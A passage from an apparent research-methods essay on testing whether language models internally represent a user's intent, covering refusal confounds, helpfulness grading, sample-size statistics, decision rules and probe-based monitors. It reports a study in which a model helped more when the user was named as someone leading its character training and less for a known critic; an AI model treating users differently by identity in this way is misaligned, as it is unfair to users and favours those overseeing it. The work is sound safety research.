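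Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also found that their readout matched the models' verdicts, including mistaken ones, better than it matched the correct labels. A representation of the intent that a model attributes to the user should likewise match the model's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. But their readout came from the last token after the model had been told to answer "Yes" or "No", so it could have reflected only the answer the model was about to give. In an intent study, the probe should use activations from before the question about the user appears.

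### Constant refusal and varying help

Using pairs in which the model answers both requests removes the most obvious effect of refusal. To find these pairs, the researcher needs to sample several replies to each wording, and even then the model may be more likely to refuse one request than the other. For example, a model that refuses one request 0.1% of the time and its partner 5% of the time will usually answer both. The researcher should also compare the refusal logits and include some pairs in which the model refuses both requests.

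This selection can bias the result towards finding nothing, because the malicious requests a model answers may be the ones whose purpose it missed. Asking the model about the user in a separate run would show how often this happens. The study should report results for all pairs as well as the selected ones.

Once refusal is constant, the test measures how much help the model gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a safety-training method from OpenAI, grades the safety and helpfulness of replies separately and reports both scores for each type of intent. For harmless tasks like choosing songs, a grader can score helpfulness alone. The grader should see the task and the reply but not the stated purpose, because a grader that disapproves of the user might rate the same list of songs as less helpful.

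A recent test shows that such measures can reveal effects that refusal rates don't show. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 borderline requests under each of 280 user identities. They recorded whether it refused, whether it gave substantive help and whether it questioned the user's motives. Well-known people in AI received about as many refusals on average as ordinary users. But when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, the model questioned the user's motives 7.3 percentage points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user was identified as Emily Bender, it questioned the user's motives 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

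The study varied identity and measured only behaviour. Outside researchers could use the same method to run the behavioural half of the intent study on closed models, varying purposes instead of names. Probing, patching and steering require access to activations, so they would have to be done on open models or by the developer.

### How many tasks are enough

Forty tasks, two intents and four phrasings make 320 prompts, or 160 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because a model that distinguishes the two intents in one phrasing of a task will often do so in the others. The cautious approach is to average each intent's scores over the four phrasings and count each task once, as correct if the malicious average is higher than the benign one.

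If the probe orders 32 of 40 tasks correctly, its success rate is p = 0.8 with n = 40. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which gives 0.65 to 0.90. Treating the 160 pairs as independent would give 0.73 to 0.85, about half as wide. The truth depends on ρ, the correlation between results for the same task. The pairs are worth roughly

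160 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones, which is 64 if ρ is 0.5 and 40 if ρ is 1.

Even the count of 40 assumes that each task has its own phrasings. If the tasks share the same four, the number of phrasings is the limit, as in Kwon's study. Similarly, claims about new topics depend on the number of topics. With eight topics, guessing would order the averages correctly in all eight once in 256 tries, but in at least seven about once in 28.

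Small studies are especially bad at supporting a null result. With ten tasks, six correct gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.83, which includes both guessing and a strong effect. Only nine or ten correct would exclude guessing. If the probe's true success rate is 80%, the chance of reaching nine is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

so the study would miss a real effect 62% of the time. With 40 tasks, it would miss the same effect only about 2% of the time, but it would still miss a true rate of 65% more often than not. Ruling out a rate of 60% when exactly half the tasks are correct takes more than 90 tasks.

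Patching can greatly reduce the sample size. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues could patch a pair only if the model had classified both members correctly, which left 15 to 25 of their 60 image pairs, depending on the model. For prompt changes, which also had to line up token by token, 26 to 36 of 57 pairs remained. At the lowest of these rates, only 10 of 40 tasks would remain. The researcher should run a pilot to measure the loss before deciding how many tasks to write.

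### Decision rules

The researcher should set the rules before looking at the test results, as Schwarz did for the transfer of probes. With 40 held-out tasks, and 70% as the lowest success rate worth detecting, they could be:

| Outcome | Required result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No decodable difference | The probe orders 14 to 22 tasks correctly, although the same procedure finds topic easily | A simple classifier can't find intent at a useful rate in these activations |
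| Decodable but inert | The probe orders at least 27 correctly and clearly beats the text-only baseline, but patching and steering do no more than their controls | The information is present, without evidence that the model uses it |
| Causal for refusal only | The interventions change refusals, but not the model's account of the user or its help on requests it answers | The direction affects refusal, whatever data it came from |
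| Causal for the account of the user and the level of help | On new topics, both change in the expected direction, while answers about the subject, possible harm and other people barely change | There is good evidence that the direction represents the user's intent |

A result of 23 to 26 is inconclusive, because the interval includes both 50% and 70%. A result of 13 or fewer means the order is reversed, which is not a null result.

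"Inert" is the hardest verdict to justify. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the winning option was decodable just after the list of options, but patching the probe's directions there had almost no effect on the answer. The same kind of patch did change the answer at the last token before the reply. A researcher studying intent who patched only the earlier position would wrongly call the information inert. Before reaching that verdict, the researcher should patch several positions together and check that patching the full activation difference at those positions changes the reply. If it doesn't, the failure of a narrower patch is weak evidence about the direction.

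Some results will fall between the rows. Holmov and colleagues changed both the model's answers about users and its refusals, which is more than a refusal direction alone would do. However, they had trained their vector to reproduce such answers, so the change in answers is partly a product of that training. They also used refusal as their main behavioural measure and did not separate intent from hostility. By these rules, their result is promising but doesn't reach the last row. A direction that changes the model's account of the user but not the help it gives wouldn't reach that row either, because it might affect only what the model reports.

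The last row would still apply only to the kinds of request in the study. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements about users had an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for cyber-misuse trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones. A developer who wanted a monitor would therefore need to repeat the test on long, natural conversations without changing the direction or threshold.
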